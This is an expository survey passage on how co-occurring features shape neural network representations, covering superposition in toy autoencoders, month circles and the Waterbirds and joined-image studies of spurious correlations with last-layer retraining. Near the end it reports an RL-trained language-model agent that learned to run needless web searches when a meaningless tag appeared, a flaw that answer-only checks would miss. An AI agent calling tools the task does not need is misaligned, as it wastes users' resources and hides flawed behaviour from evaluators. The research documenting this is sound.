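In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) warns that a theorem about linearised training may explain why a wide network converges without explaining how it learns features. The results here have similar limits. The proofs cover networks with at most one hidden layer and assume that core and spurious features occupy separate inputs, which may not hold for the pixels of a photograph. The qualitative patterns did carry over to image classifiers. Qiu and colleagues found similar learning curves on Waterbirds, and the noise condition roughly predicted when further training would help. None of these studies tested a language model, and their formulas don't show what share of exceptions would be safe for one.

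The size of the hidden layer also matters. The parity networks had 100 neurons, enough for each feature to have its own group. Qiu and colleagues warn that in a small network, the spurious feature may take up so much of the capacity that the network never learns the core feature.

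## How co-occurrence shapes the directions in small compressed networks

An autoencoder must reproduce its whole input after passing it through a narrower layer, so it has less freedom to ignore features than a classifier, which can neglect any feature its labels do not require. It often stores features in superposition, and which directions overlap depends largely on which features occur together. Researchers study this in small networks with input features they chose, so they can compare what the network stores with what was in the input.

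### Interference as noise

The usual starting point is the toy model of superposition, from 2022. Its input is a list $f$ of $d$ invented feature values. In the basic version, each value is usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the rest. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $d$, and uses the same weights to expand it again:

$$h = Wf, \qquad \hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

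Column $w_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction for feature $i$, $b$ is a list of adjustable constants called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat f$ and $f$.

Interference is what other features add to the dot product of $h$ with $w_i$. In the toy model it is noise. The trained network reduces it by keeping most overlaps between feature directions small or negative, and the ReLU, helped by slightly negative biases, removes what remains. This works because the features are sparse, meaning few are present at once. Without the ReLU, the network stores only as many features as it has dimensions.

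The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the smallest case, two independent features stored in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Whether a layer "contains" a feature therefore depends on the decoder and on the input distribution, which changes whenever feature co-occurrence changes.

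### Two features in one dimension

Suppose each of the two features is either present (1) or absent (0), and the biases are zero. The network could give them opposite directions, with weights 1 and −1, so that the layer stores $f_1 - f_2$. Or it could give them the same direction, with both weights $1/\sqrt2$, so that the layer stores $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt2$.

| Input | Rebuilt from opposite directions | Rebuilt from a shared direction |
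|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (½, ½) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (½, ½) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

Opposite directions reconstruct the inputs perfectly if the two features never occur together. If the features always occur together, the shared direction works perfectly, since the network only has to rebuild (1, 1) and (0, 0). But if either feature then appears alone, the network outputs (½, ½). The stored number is 0.71 whichever feature appears, so no decoder could tell which one was present. This is the entangled case from the bird example, where the network computed only $b + w$.

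A few exceptions in the training data would not prevent this. The shared direction gives a squared error of ½ whenever one feature appears alone, while opposite directions give a squared error of 2 whenever both appear. Of these two arrangements, the shared direction has the lower average error as long as examples with only one of the features are less than four times as common as examples with both.

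### Interference as help

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue that the picture of interference as noise is incomplete for realistic data, because features in real text are correlated. They kept the toy model's network but replaced the invented features with words. They used the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after leaving out prepositions and other very common words. They grouped the text into chunks of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and represented each chunk as a "bag of words", a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that records which words the chunk contains but not their order. They used about 1.6 million chunks for training and 180,000 for validation.

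The reconstruction of word $i$ splits into two parts:

$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\underbrace{\|w_i\|^2 f_i}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j\neq i} (w_i\cdot w_j)\, f_j}_{\text{interference}} + b_i\Big)$$

The signal comes from the word itself, and the interference comes from the other words in the chunk. In the two-feature example with a shared direction, the signal and the interference each equal ½ when both features are present, so half of each feature's reconstruction comes from the other.

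The same thing can happen with thousands of features. The principal components of a dataset are the perpendicular directions along which it varies most, in descending order. An autoencoder without a ReLU does best by keeping the top $m$ of them. If the data vary along no more than $m$ directions, the interference on feature $i$ is exactly $(1-\|w_i\|^2)f_i$, the part missing from the signal. In word data, a limited number of components captures much of the variation but not all of it, and the remainder causes errors that the ReLU and negative biases can suppress. Prieto and colleagues therefore expect a network both to use interference and to suppress it, sometimes for the same word.

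Sharing directions also requires smaller weights. Each $\|w_i\|^2$ has to be about 1 to rebuild every word from its own signal, so the squared weights add up to about 10,000. Keeping the top $m$ components requires a total of only $m$, which was 200 in the narrowest of the word networks. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, therefore pushes the network towards shared directions, as does a narrow layer.

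Prieto and colleagues observed both effects. In a small test with 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a ring, the network reproduced the ring when the layer had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it mostly arranged the features in opposite pairs, as in the original toy model, and with 12 it gave each feature its own direction. On the word data, a layer of 200 dimensions grouped the words by topic. The grouping weakened at 800 dimensions and reappeared when they added weight decay.

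Weight decay can merge two features even when the layer has room for both. Suppose an autoencoder with two dimensions and no ReLU minimises the average squared error plus $\lambda$ times the total squared weight. If exactly one feature is present in a share $q$ of samples, and each feature appears alone equally often, the network reproduces the difference between them at a fraction $1-\lambda/q$ of its true size, or not at all if $q$ is below $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and $q = 0.02$, the network reconstructs (1, 0) as roughly (0.75, 0.25). If $q$ is 0.01 or less, the reconstruction is roughly (½, ½), the same as with only one dimension.

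### December, Christmas and the Beatles

Month names show how patterns in text carry over into a network's weights. Neighboring months appear in the same chunks of text more often than distant ones, so January co-occurs more with February and December than with August. When Prieto and colleagues plotted the twelve months along the top two principal components of the raw data, they got a circle in calendar order. The directions that a network with a 1,000-dimensional layer learned for the months formed the same circle.

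The directions for words such as "Christmas" and "summer" lie near those for the months they occur with. If a chunk of text contains both "December" and "Christmas", the overlap between their directions raises the reconstructed value for "Christmas". If a chunk mentions all twelve months but not "Christmas", that value stays almost at zero because the months' contributions nearly cancel.

Prieto and colleagues then compared each word's reconstruction in real chunks with its reconstruction when it was the only word in the input. The network reconstructed "Christmas" on its own as 0.2 instead of 1. For "Beatles" and the band members' surnames, they measured accuracy by $R^2$, the share of a word's variance that the network reproduces, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. These words scored above 0.5 in real chunks but close to zero alone. The surrounding words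 improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81 per cent of the validation chunks that contained it, and the figure for "Christmas" was the same. For "mbar", a unit of air pressure that appears alongside words like "barometric", the context helped in every chunk.

The network reconstructs "Beatles" largely by inferring it from related words. The negative bias keeps the network from reconstructing "Beatles" when only the related words are present, but it also weakens the reconstruction when "Beatles" appears in an unusual context. Prieto and colleagues acknowledge this drawback for "Christmas" and "mbar".

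Prieto and colleagues also say that interference will line up imperfectly with the signal if the correlations in the test data differ from those in training. The two-feature example shows the worst case, in which the partner's half of the reconstruction is missing. They did not test such a shift, because their validation chunks came from the same corpus as the training chunks. The one-word inputs come closest, but they remove all context, which no real text does. A direct test would put "Beatles" into chunks about an unrelated subject, such as chemistry, and measure how often the network fails to reconstruct the word and how often it falsely adds words that usually accompany it.

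Rarer words would probably do worse in such a test. As Prieto and colleagues widened the layer, the directions for the months separated until they were nearly perpendicular, while those for the less frequent Roman numerals still overlapped. They say the Beatles words don't get nearly independent directions because those words are infrequent. Sharing directions was not enough on its own to recover most words. In one network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to the researchers' chosen standard, but another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one.

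In these experiments, words that the network barely reproduced, with an $R^2$ below 0.3, still formed sensible topic clusters. In the 200-dimensional network, medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology each had their own region before the network could rebuild many of the individual words. A researcher who found the direction for a rare disease among the medical terms might conclude that the network encodes the disease, when it may encode little more than that the word is medical.

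### Evidence that networks keep co-occurring features apart

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) reports nearly the opposite result, that features which are often active together take directions that reduce their interference. All four researchers also worked on the bag-of-words experiments.

Their main small network is a classifier. The input contains a group of numbers for each class, and the correct label is the class whose group has the largest total. As in the toy model, most numbers are zero and the others lie between 0 and 1. The network has to pass this information through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. Stevinson and colleagues varied the correlations in the training data:

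- **Independent.** Each number is active or inactive regardless of the others.
- **Paired.** Whenever a number belonging to one class is active, so is a partner belonging to another class.
- **Ring.** The classes form a ring, and neighbours are often active together.

With paired data, the directions of partner classes were at right angles, so neither interfered with the other. The other angles varied between training runs. With ring data, the order of the directions was also fixed. For six classes in two dimensions, the average correlation between the arrangements from runs with different random starts was 0.18 for independent data, 0.47 for paired data and 0.92 for ring data. The higher agreement with paired and ring data shows that correlations in the data constrain the geometry. The right angles in the paired condition are better evidence that the networks avoid interference between co-active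 classes, because agreement between runs would be just as high if every run placed those classes side by side.

The toy model of 2022 had already produced both behaviours. Features that were always active together took perpendicular directions when there was room. With less room, they lay side by side, and when capacity was too short even for that, they merged into a single direction for their sum. (Features that were never active together tended to take opposite directions. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) likewise gives both rare co-occurrence and a structural relation between features as reasons for them to share dimensions.)

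At least three differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement. One is what the network has to recover. Suppose two partner classes are active with strengths 0.9 and 0.4. The label depends on which is stronger, but a shared direction would store only their sum, 1.3, from which the network couldn't tell. This problem doesn't arise in the bag-of-words network, because two words that are both present both have the value 1.

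The strengths of features matter even if the task is reconstruction. When two features are always active together, with independent strengths between 0 and 1, the difference between them accounts for an eighth of their average squared size. A shared direction discards that eighth, but it discards nothing for words that are always present or absent together. This would help explain why the 2022 network, which also had to reproduce independent strengths, separated its correlated features when it could.

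The pattern of correlations also differs. A feature in an isolated pair can share a direction with only one other feature, whereas hundreds of words on the same topic can share a single direction. Prieto and colleagues point out that every principal component of the 2022 paired data carried significant variance, so no small set of components was worth keeping at the expense of the rest.

The third difference is the pressure to compress. Prieto and colleagues saw the most sharing with narrow layers or weight decay. On their 12-feature ring, the same kind of network moved from sharing to opposite pairs to separate directions as the layer widened. Neither group changed the task while keeping the data fixed, so the relative importance of these explanations is unknown. Stevinson and colleagues say it is an open question whether networks suppress interference or use it.

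A strong correlation between two features in the training data is not enough to predict that a network has entangled them. If their directions are perpendicular, either feature can appear alone when the correlation breaks, without losing any of its signal or producing a false trace of the other.

Features can have neighbouring directions even if they never occurred together. Stevinson and colleagues also trained image classifiers on photos with one label each, so "cat" and "dog" never appeared as labels for the same photo. The directions for these classes still ended up close together. They suggest that the arrangement reflects which classes the network confuses. When they started from a network pretrained on millions of other photos, it classified nearly every image correctly, and the class directions were about equally spaced, in an order that varied at random between runs.

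### Circles from text and circles for arithmetic

Circles of months also appear inside large language models. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive them from co-occurrence alone. Their theory concerns word embeddings, which are vectors that a simple model learns from how often each pair of words appears close together. Suppose that, apart from how common each month's name is, this frequency depends only on the number of months between them. The theory then shows that the components of the learned vectors are waves over the calendar. The strongest pair places month $t$ at

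$$\big(\cos(2\pi t/12),\ \sin(2\pi t/12)\big)$$

which is a circle. Weaker components with shorter waves add ripples. The predicted shapes matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of language models.

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the argument to other symmetries. In Bach's chorales, for example, how often two chords appear near each other depends largely on the musical relation between them. The chord vectors form the circle of fifths, as the theory predicts.

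Karkada and colleagues also deleted every co-occurrence between two months from the statistics of a 25,000-word vocabulary and computed new 1,000-dimensional embeddings. The months still formed a circle in the right order because their co-occurrences with other words preserved it. For example, "ski" appears more with December than with August, and "beach" does the reverse. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but number words did not help. This suggests that removing the examples in which two features occur together may not separate them if other features still connect them. The experiment changed the training statistics, so it doesn't show how an already trained network responds to new data.

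Some circles come from the computation a network learns to do. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers from 0 to 112, with sums starting again from 0 after 112. Each pair of numbers occurred only once in the training and validation data combined, so no number was correlated with another. The network's vectors for the numbers still contained circles, because it used sines and cosines to do the addition. Similarly, a network that learned to give the compass direction from one US city to another developed an internal map of the cities. A linear probe fitted to some cities predicted the coordinates of others with an $R^2$ of 0.98.

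To check that the networks used these structures, Prieto and colleagues removed parts of the vectors. Accuracy at addition fell from 100 to 94 per cent when they kept only the directions that encoded the sines and cosines, and to 3 per cent when they removed only those directions. For the map, accuracy fell from 98 to 93 per cent in the first test and to 22 per cent in the second.

A value-coding feature is one whose direction encodes a quantity, such as latitude. The word features in the earlier experiments are presence-coding, because their directions indicate whether something is in the input. Both kinds can form circles that look much the same when plotted. Prieto and colleagues propose checking whether the shape matches the pattern of co-occurrence in the data. If it does, the shape may come from the data. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the network probably uses the shape for a computation.

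This distinction matters for distribution shift. The addition network classified pairs it had never seen with perfect accuracy, so it did not depend on familiar combinations as the reconstruction of "Beatles" does. But a model can also use a circle that came from co-occurrence. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models use circular structure to answer questions such as which month comes five months after November. A match with co-occurrence therefore suggests where a shape came from, but finding out whether the model uses it requires an intervention like the one on the addition network.

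### From small networks to large ones

Experiments on small networks can show that a mechanism is possible and under what conditions it appears, but not how common it is in a large language model, because nobody has listed the large model's features in advance. Without that list, the amount of compression is also unknown. A larger model has more dimensions, but as Stevinson and colleagues note, it also has more concepts to represent.

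The tasks also differ, because the bag-of-words network has to reproduce every word in its input, while a language model needs only the information that helps it predict text. Prieto and colleagues did find month circles and topic clusters in a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, but they had trained it to list all the words it had seen so far, which is also a form of reproduction. Their autoencoders also use the same weights to store and recover each feature, a restriction that large models don't have.

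Overlap also does less damage than merging, because the network may still encode which feature was present even when a simple readout fails. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points to sparse coding methods that can use this information for new combinations of features. The toy experiments do not establish whether overlap or merging is typical of correlated features in large models.

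A large model can also correct an ambiguous representation over many layers. Karkada and colleagues gave a language model a prompt whose context made clear that "May" meant the month, and the representations of the months became more circular from layer to layer. Their theory gives each word one fixed vector, so it does not cover this effect.

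## Classifiers trained on planted correlations

Researchers can't check a real image classifier against its inputs as they can a toy network, because nobody has a complete list of the features in an ordinary photograph. Instead, they plant a correlation by building a training set in which a spurious feature of their choosing accompanies the label in most or all examples. They train a classifier on this set and test it on every combination of label and spurious feature. Each combination is called a group, and accuracy on the worst group measures how the classifier behaves when the correlation breaks.

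### Waterbirds and joined images

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans or lakes, and the land backgrounds show forests. The 4,795 training photos fall into four groups:

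| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would get 95 per cent of these photos right and every photo in the two small groups wrong. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough unusual photos to measure accuracy on them.

After long training, Sagawa and colleagues' network classified every training photo correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On new photos it scored 97.3 per cent on average, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, but only 60 per cent on its worst group. It had fitted the exceptions in the training set without learning a rule that worked reliably on new photos like them.

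A second design makes each image by placing a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset above a small photo from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The label depends on the photo, and the digit is the spurious feature. Kirichenko and colleagues used two digits (0 and 1) and two kinds of photo (cars and trucks), with the digit matching the label in 95, 99 or 100 per cent of training images. A version with ten classes has 4,180 training images of each class with its usual digit and 24 with each of the other nine, so the digit matches the label in about 95 per cent of images. Digits are much easier to recognise than trucks, which makes this a harsh test of whether a network learns the harder feature. Researchers can also swap one half of an image without changing the other.

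### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that fails on the unusual groups doesn't encode the core feature, or encodes it but gives it too little weight. For Waterbirds, they used ResNet-50, a standard image network, already trained to classify ImageNet photos. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Train the whole network on the skewed data in the usual way.
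2. Discard the readout and freeze all the other layers.
3. Take a separate, smaller set of photos, keep everything in its smallest group, and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups. The background is now uncorrelated with the bird.
4. Run these photos through the frozen layers, record the last representation of each, and fit a new linear readout to predict the bird. A penalty on the total size of the weights pushes many of them to zero.
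5. Repeat the fit on ten random draws and average the weights.

The new readout is in effect a probe for the type of bird, fitted on data without the correlation. It raised accuracy on the worst group from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent. Average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent, as one would expect if the network relied less on a background that usually matches the bird type. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is the label and gender is the spurious feature, accuracy on the worst group rose from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent.

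The balanced Waterbirds photos were too few to teach the network about birds on their own. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained every layer from scratch on those photos, accuracy on the worst group was only 35.6 per cent. The frozen layers must therefore have supplied most of the information the new readout used.

Two further tests support this. A network trained on the skewed photos scored 73.8 per cent on its worst group with backgrounds present, but 93.7 per cent when the same birds appeared on plain grey. A network trained on balanced photos scored only slightly higher on grey, at 94.7 per cent. The first network's score for a whole photo was also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This resembles the toy classifier with output $b + 3w$, where both features were available but the readout gave the background too much weight.

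Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used the same procedure in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* to examine training methods designed to resist spurious correlations. The best known is group DRO, which concentrates training on whichever group the network currently handles worst, and so requires a group label for every training example. On Waterbirds, group DRO reached 90.6 per cent accuracy on the worst group, against 68.8 per cent for ordinary training. After both readouts were retrained, group DRO reached 90 per cent and ordinary training 91.1 per cent. On six datasets of images and text, no specialised method beat ordinary training by more than one or two percentage points once both had new readouts, so the specialised methods had mostly improved the readout.

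These two papers introduced the view that a network trained on a spurious correlation still represents the core feature and fails only in how it uses it. Kirichenko and colleagues attributed the failure to the weights that the last layer assigns to features. They accepted that a network can suppress a useful feature in constructed cases, such as Hermann and Lampinen's, but thought that many practical problems were different.

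### How much the network knew beforehand

A network can have a feature after training on correlated data because it learned the feature despite the correlation, or because it already had the feature when that training began. Kirichenko and colleagues varied the ImageNet pretraining, which helps to distinguish the two explanations. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Training of the frozen layers | Waterbirds, old readout | Waterbirds, new readout | CelebA, old readout | CelebA, new readout |
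|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the skewed dataset | 74.9 | 92.9 | 46.9 | 88.3 |
| The skewed dataset only | 6.9 | 53.9 | 39.8 | 85.0 |
| ImageNet only | – | 88.7 | – | 73.1 |

Most of the success on Waterbirds comes from ImageNet. With the new readout, layers trained only on ImageNet reached 88.7 per cent accuracy, while layers trained only on Waterbirds reached 53.9 per cent, little better than guessing. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to the small number of photos in Waterbirds. On CelebA, which has more than 160,000 training images, the network learned most of what it needed about hair colour without ImageNet.

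Kirichenko and colleagues removed all 240 exceptions from the Waterbirds training set, which made the correlation perfect. The resulting network scored 31.9 per cent on its worst group, and a new readout, fitted on balanced photos, raised this to 89.9 per cent. ImageNet pretraining alone gives almost the same figure. The experiment therefore shows that training on a perfect correlation did not destroy an existing encoding of the bird, but it provides little evidence that a network would learn one under those conditions.

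### Perfect correlations without earlier training

The joined images are a better test because Kirichenko and colleagues trained those networks from random weights. When the digit in the top half always matched the label, the networks misclassified every image in their worst group. A new readout still reached high accuracy if the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but its accuracy was much lower if the bottom half showed a car or truck.

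Even the good results need a control, because layers trained on one kind of image may be useful for recognising another. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top digit alone, then fitted new readouts for the bottom half of the joined images. These readouts reached 92.5 per cent accuracy for digits, 92.1 for clothing and 61.4 for cars and trucks, where guessing gives 50. When the correlation was perfect, networks trained on the whole joined images did no better than this control for clothing or vehicles, but clearly beat it for digits, reaching 99 per cent. When the correlation was 99 or 95 per cent, they beat the control on all three tasks and came close to the accuracy of networks trained without the spurious digit.

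Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, used a different kind of perfect correlation. The photos showed automobiles, trucks, cats and dogs, and each digit appeared with only two of these classes during training. The digit 1, for example, appeared only with automobiles and cats. The digit therefore narrowed the answer to two classes, and the photo determined which was correct.

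Du then tested the network on all combinations. The network almost always classified by the digit. When the digit was 1, it predicted "automobile" or "cat" 99.73 per cent of the time and classified 99 per cent of the dogs as cats. Overall accuracy was 49.24 per cent, about what one would expect if the network were right only when the digit matched the photo. Retraining the last layer on data without the correlation raised accuracy to 68.12 per cent. A network trained on the photos alone reached 87.75 per cent.

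Most errors were between classes in the same broad category, vehicle or animal. Before any retraining, the network assigned 96.83 per cent of the photos to the right category, and the new readout raised this to 97.55 per cent. Among photos placed in the right category, the retrained network picked the right class about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for the network trained on photos alone and 50 per cent for guessing.

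The training task explains this pattern. With the digit 1 present, the network had to distinguish automobiles from cats, and with the other digit, trucks from dogs. Both tasks require it to tell vehicles from animals, but not automobiles from trucks, because the digit always distinguished those two. The network encoded the part of the core feature that the digit could not replace, and much less of the rest. This agrees with the theoretical models, in which a network does not need to learn the core feature when a spurious one always matches the label.

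Du suggests that the network may have lost information about the photos in its intermediate layers. It may also never have learned the distinction, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. A nonlinear readout might also have recovered more information.

### Measuring the mixture inside a network

Retraining can also fall short when the exceptions are numerous enough for the network to learn the core feature. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trained a smaller ResNet from random weights on the ten-class joined images and measured how much each half influenced the output. Let $f(x)$ be the network's list of outputs for image $x$. They replaced the photo with one from another image while keeping the digit, and added up the absolute changes in the outputs. This gives the core effect, $E_{\mathrm{core}}$. Replacing the digit while keeping the photo gives the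 spurious effect, $E_{\mathrm{spu}}$. The Core Effect Percentage is

$$\mathrm{CEP} = 100\% \times \text{average over } x \text{ of } \frac{E_{\mathrm{core}}(x)}{E_{\mathrm{core}}(x)+E_{\mathrm{spu}}(x)}$$

If a new photo changes the outputs by 6 in total and a new digit changes them by 2, the score is 75 per cent. Scores range from 0 for a network that uses only the digit to 100 for one that uses only the photo.

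| Network | CEP of the output (%) |
|---|---|
| Trained without the correlation | 95.6 |
| Trained with the correlation | 69.9 |
| The same, with a new readout | 81.6 |
| The same, with a new two-layer readout | 83.0 |
| The same, with a new readout and a retrained last convolutional layer | 85.7 |
| The same, with a new readout and attention pooling | 95.2 |

The digit's share of the influence was 30.1 per cent after ordinary training, 18.4 per cent after retraining the last layer, and 4.4 per cent in the network trained without the correlation. Retraining the last layer thus removed a little less than half of the excess over that network.

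Chew and Wang traced the remainder to the step where the network averages its feature maps. The last convolutional layer produces 512 of these maps, each a small grid with one number for each region of the image. The network then averages each map into a single number, and the 512 averages form the last representation. When Chew and Wang calculated the CEP for whole maps, many scored around 50 per cent, meaning that both halves of the image affected them. But most individual locations within a map scored close to 0 or 100 per cent. The same map might respond to a digit near the top and to a truck near the bottom, and averaging would combine the two responses.

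They therefore replaced the plain average with attention pooling, a weighted average whose weights depend on the image. They trained the attention pooling and a new readout on 1,000 balanced images, keeping the earlier layers frozen. The output then depended on the photo almost as much as in a network trained without the correlation. When they trained the same components to identify the digit instead, the CEP fell to 6.1 per cent. The feature maps contained both features in separable form, so whether this network's features count as entangled depends on which layer is examined.

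One step in this diagnosis is less secure, because two features can be separable even when a single number responds to both. Suppose one average equals $t + d$ and another equals $t + 2d$, where $t$ is the response to the truck and $d$ the response to the digit. A linear readout can recover $t$ by doubling the first average and subtracting the second. The CEP of single maps cannot show whether such a combination exists. The new readout's score of 81.6 per cent suggests that none was easy to find with 1,000 images, but more images might have revealed a better combination.

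The CEP also measures the digit's influence, not the network's accuracy. On images where the digit did not match the label, the original network was right 67.5 per cent of the time. A new readout raised this to 75.6 per cent, and attention pooling to 79 per cent. Even with the digit's influence almost gone, about a fifth of the answers were still wrong. Many of those errors probably come from the network encoding the photos poorly, which changing the final layers cannot fix. Chew and Wang acknowledge this limit.

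### What decides how much survives

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network from random weights to sort coloured digits into five classes. Each class usually appeared in its own colour, and they varied the strength of this correlation. With no correlation, the network scored 94.5 per cent on its worst group.

| Share of training images in the usual colour | Worst group, old readout (%) | Worst group, new readout (%) |
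|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1 | 93.8 |
| 90% | 66.0 | 92.6 |
| 95% | 40.8 | 91.6 |
| 99.5% | 0.0 | 80.4 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 77.3 |

The network's accuracy fell well before its representation deteriorated. When 95 per cent of the images had the usual colour, accuracy had more than halved, but a new readout recovered nearly all of the loss. The representation was noticeably worse only when images in other colours were very rare or absent, and even then it supported far better answers than the network gave.

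The relative difficulty of the two features also matters. When the features were perfectly correlated, a network that could rely on one digit still encoded a second digit well, but it did not encode a car or truck well. This is expected if the network first fits the labels using the easier feature.

Differences in training can change a network's behaviour much more than its representation. In one comparison on Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues made the penalty on large weights ten times stronger. Accuracy on the worst group fell from 74.9 to 24.1 per cent, but with new readouts the two networks reached 92.9 and 88 per cent. The type of network and its pretraining affect the representation more. Izmailov and colleagues reached 97 per cent on the worst group in Waterbirds by starting from a stronger pretrained network and using only ordinary training and a new readout. They also found that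 networks with better accuracy on ordinary test data tended to represent the core feature better.

The choice of layer matters if core and spurious features occupy different parts of the image, because a later layer may combine features that an earlier one kept separate. When they occupy the same pixels, as colour and shape do in coloured digits, location doesn't help separate them, and Chew and Wang found that attention pooling did about as well as an ordinary new readout in this case.

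These factors largely explain the difference between the optimistic and pessimistic results. New readouts worked best where the training data included exceptions to the correlation or the network had already learned the core feature elsewhere, and worst where the correlation was perfect, the core feature was hard and the network started from random weights. The experiments aren't enough to predict results for cases in between, partly because few vary more than one factor at a time.

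### A cue that triggers a web search

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, applied the design to language models acting as agents. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and let it search the web or run Python code. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries responses and receives a reward for correct answers. The training set contained 500 factual questions, for which a search is useful, and 500 maths problems, for which code is more useful. They attached a cue to every factual question and to none of the maths problems. One cue was a tag that looked like a web-index reference but contained no information about whether a question required a search.

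Yang and colleagues then gave the trained agent maths problems with and without the web-index tag. On a set of school-level problems, it searched the web for 40.1 per cent of those with the tag and 0.9 per cent of those without. On harder problems like those in the training set, the figures were 22.6 and 2.7 per cent. Its answers were only slightly less accurate with the tag, so a test that checked only the answers could easily have missed the needless searches. The reward did not penalise these searches if the answer was right. When the researchers added a penalty for tool calls that another language model judged unnecessary, the tag's effect almost disappeared.

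The strength of the correlation mattered here too. One cue, an instruction to mark the final answer with tags, raised searches on the harder maths problems by 21.7 percentage points when the correlation was perfect and by about 12 points at 90 and 80 per cent. At 70 per cent it had no effect. Yang and colleagues trained only one agent for each setting, so the correlation at which the effect disappears is uncertain.

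Two further conditions seem to affect whether a cue becomes linked to a tool, and neither has a close parallel in the image experiments. When Yang and colleagues attached cues resembling the header of a Python program to the maths problems, the cues did not clearly increase the use of Python on factual questions. The agent had improved at factual questions during training but hardly at maths, and they suggest that the link forms only if the agent learns to use the tool well. The meaning of the cue also mattered. When they attached the code-like cues to factual questions instead, searches on maths problems rose by at most 3.5 points. A language model already associates a web-index tag with searching, whereas a ResNet starting from random weights has no reason to associate the digit 1 with trucks.

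Yang and colleagues measured only behaviour, not the model's activations. The agent did not search on most of the tagged maths problems, which suggests that it still responded to the question itself. Its low search rate on untagged problems is weaker evidence, because every untagged question in training was a maths problem, so an agent that followed only the tag would have behaved the same way. A researcher could test whether the model encoded the kind of question separately from the cue by fitting a probe to its activations on both kinds of question, each with and without the tag. This would be equivalent to retraining the last layer on balanced photos.

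### From planted correlations to natural ones

Someone who plants a correlation knows which feature is spurious and can create the missing combinations of feature and label. Last-layer retraining depends on both, because it needs a balanced dataset, and nobody can collect one to correct a correlation they haven't noticed. Sagawa and colleagues filled the rare groups in their Waterbirds test set by pasting more birds onto unusual backgrounds, but they note that they couldn't do this for their portraits or texts.

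When researchers plant a correlation, they can also train a baseline network on data without it, which is rarely possible with natural correlations. Du could train a network on the photos alone, and Chew and Wang could train one on images without the correlation. Without such a baseline, researchers can compare representations with one another but not with what the network would have learned from clean data. For example, Izmailov and colleagues included a set of chest X-rays in which most patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain in their chest. On these X-rays too, new readouts left little difference between the training methods, which could mean that all of them encoded the disease well or that all encoded it equally badly.

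*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) studies a correlation that arose naturally in photos of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them, and none of the malignant ones did, so Le and colleagues pasted patches into some photos of malignant lesions. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4 to 85.8 per cent, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3 to 77.7 per cent.

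Neither of these groups contains a patch, so much of the change looks like a general shift towards answering "malignant". Balancing the data could cause that shift on its own, because the original training set had more than seven times as many benign lesions as malignant ones. The original network was also about as accurate on malignant lesions with a pasted patch (65 per cent) as without one (64.4 per cent). If it had learned to treat patches as a sign of a benign lesion, it should have done much worse with them. Perhaps it responded differently to pasted patches than to real ones, in which case even a partly natural dataset may not test the correlation that the network learned.

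Le and colleagues also looked at which regions of the photo activated individual neurons. Some neurons responded to the lesion and others to the patch. A third group responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one, and the new readout still used some of these neurons. This evidence comes from heatmaps, which Le and colleagues concede may be inaccurate.

Natural features may also be harder to separate than a bird and a pasted background. Image networks often classify by texture where people would use shape. When shown pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, an ordinary ResNet-50 chose the shape in 21.4 per cent of the cases where it chose either. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new readout on images with their natural textures removed, which raised the figure to 34 per cent. Training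 the whole network on such images raises it to 81.4 per cent, so most of the improvement required changes to the earlier layers.

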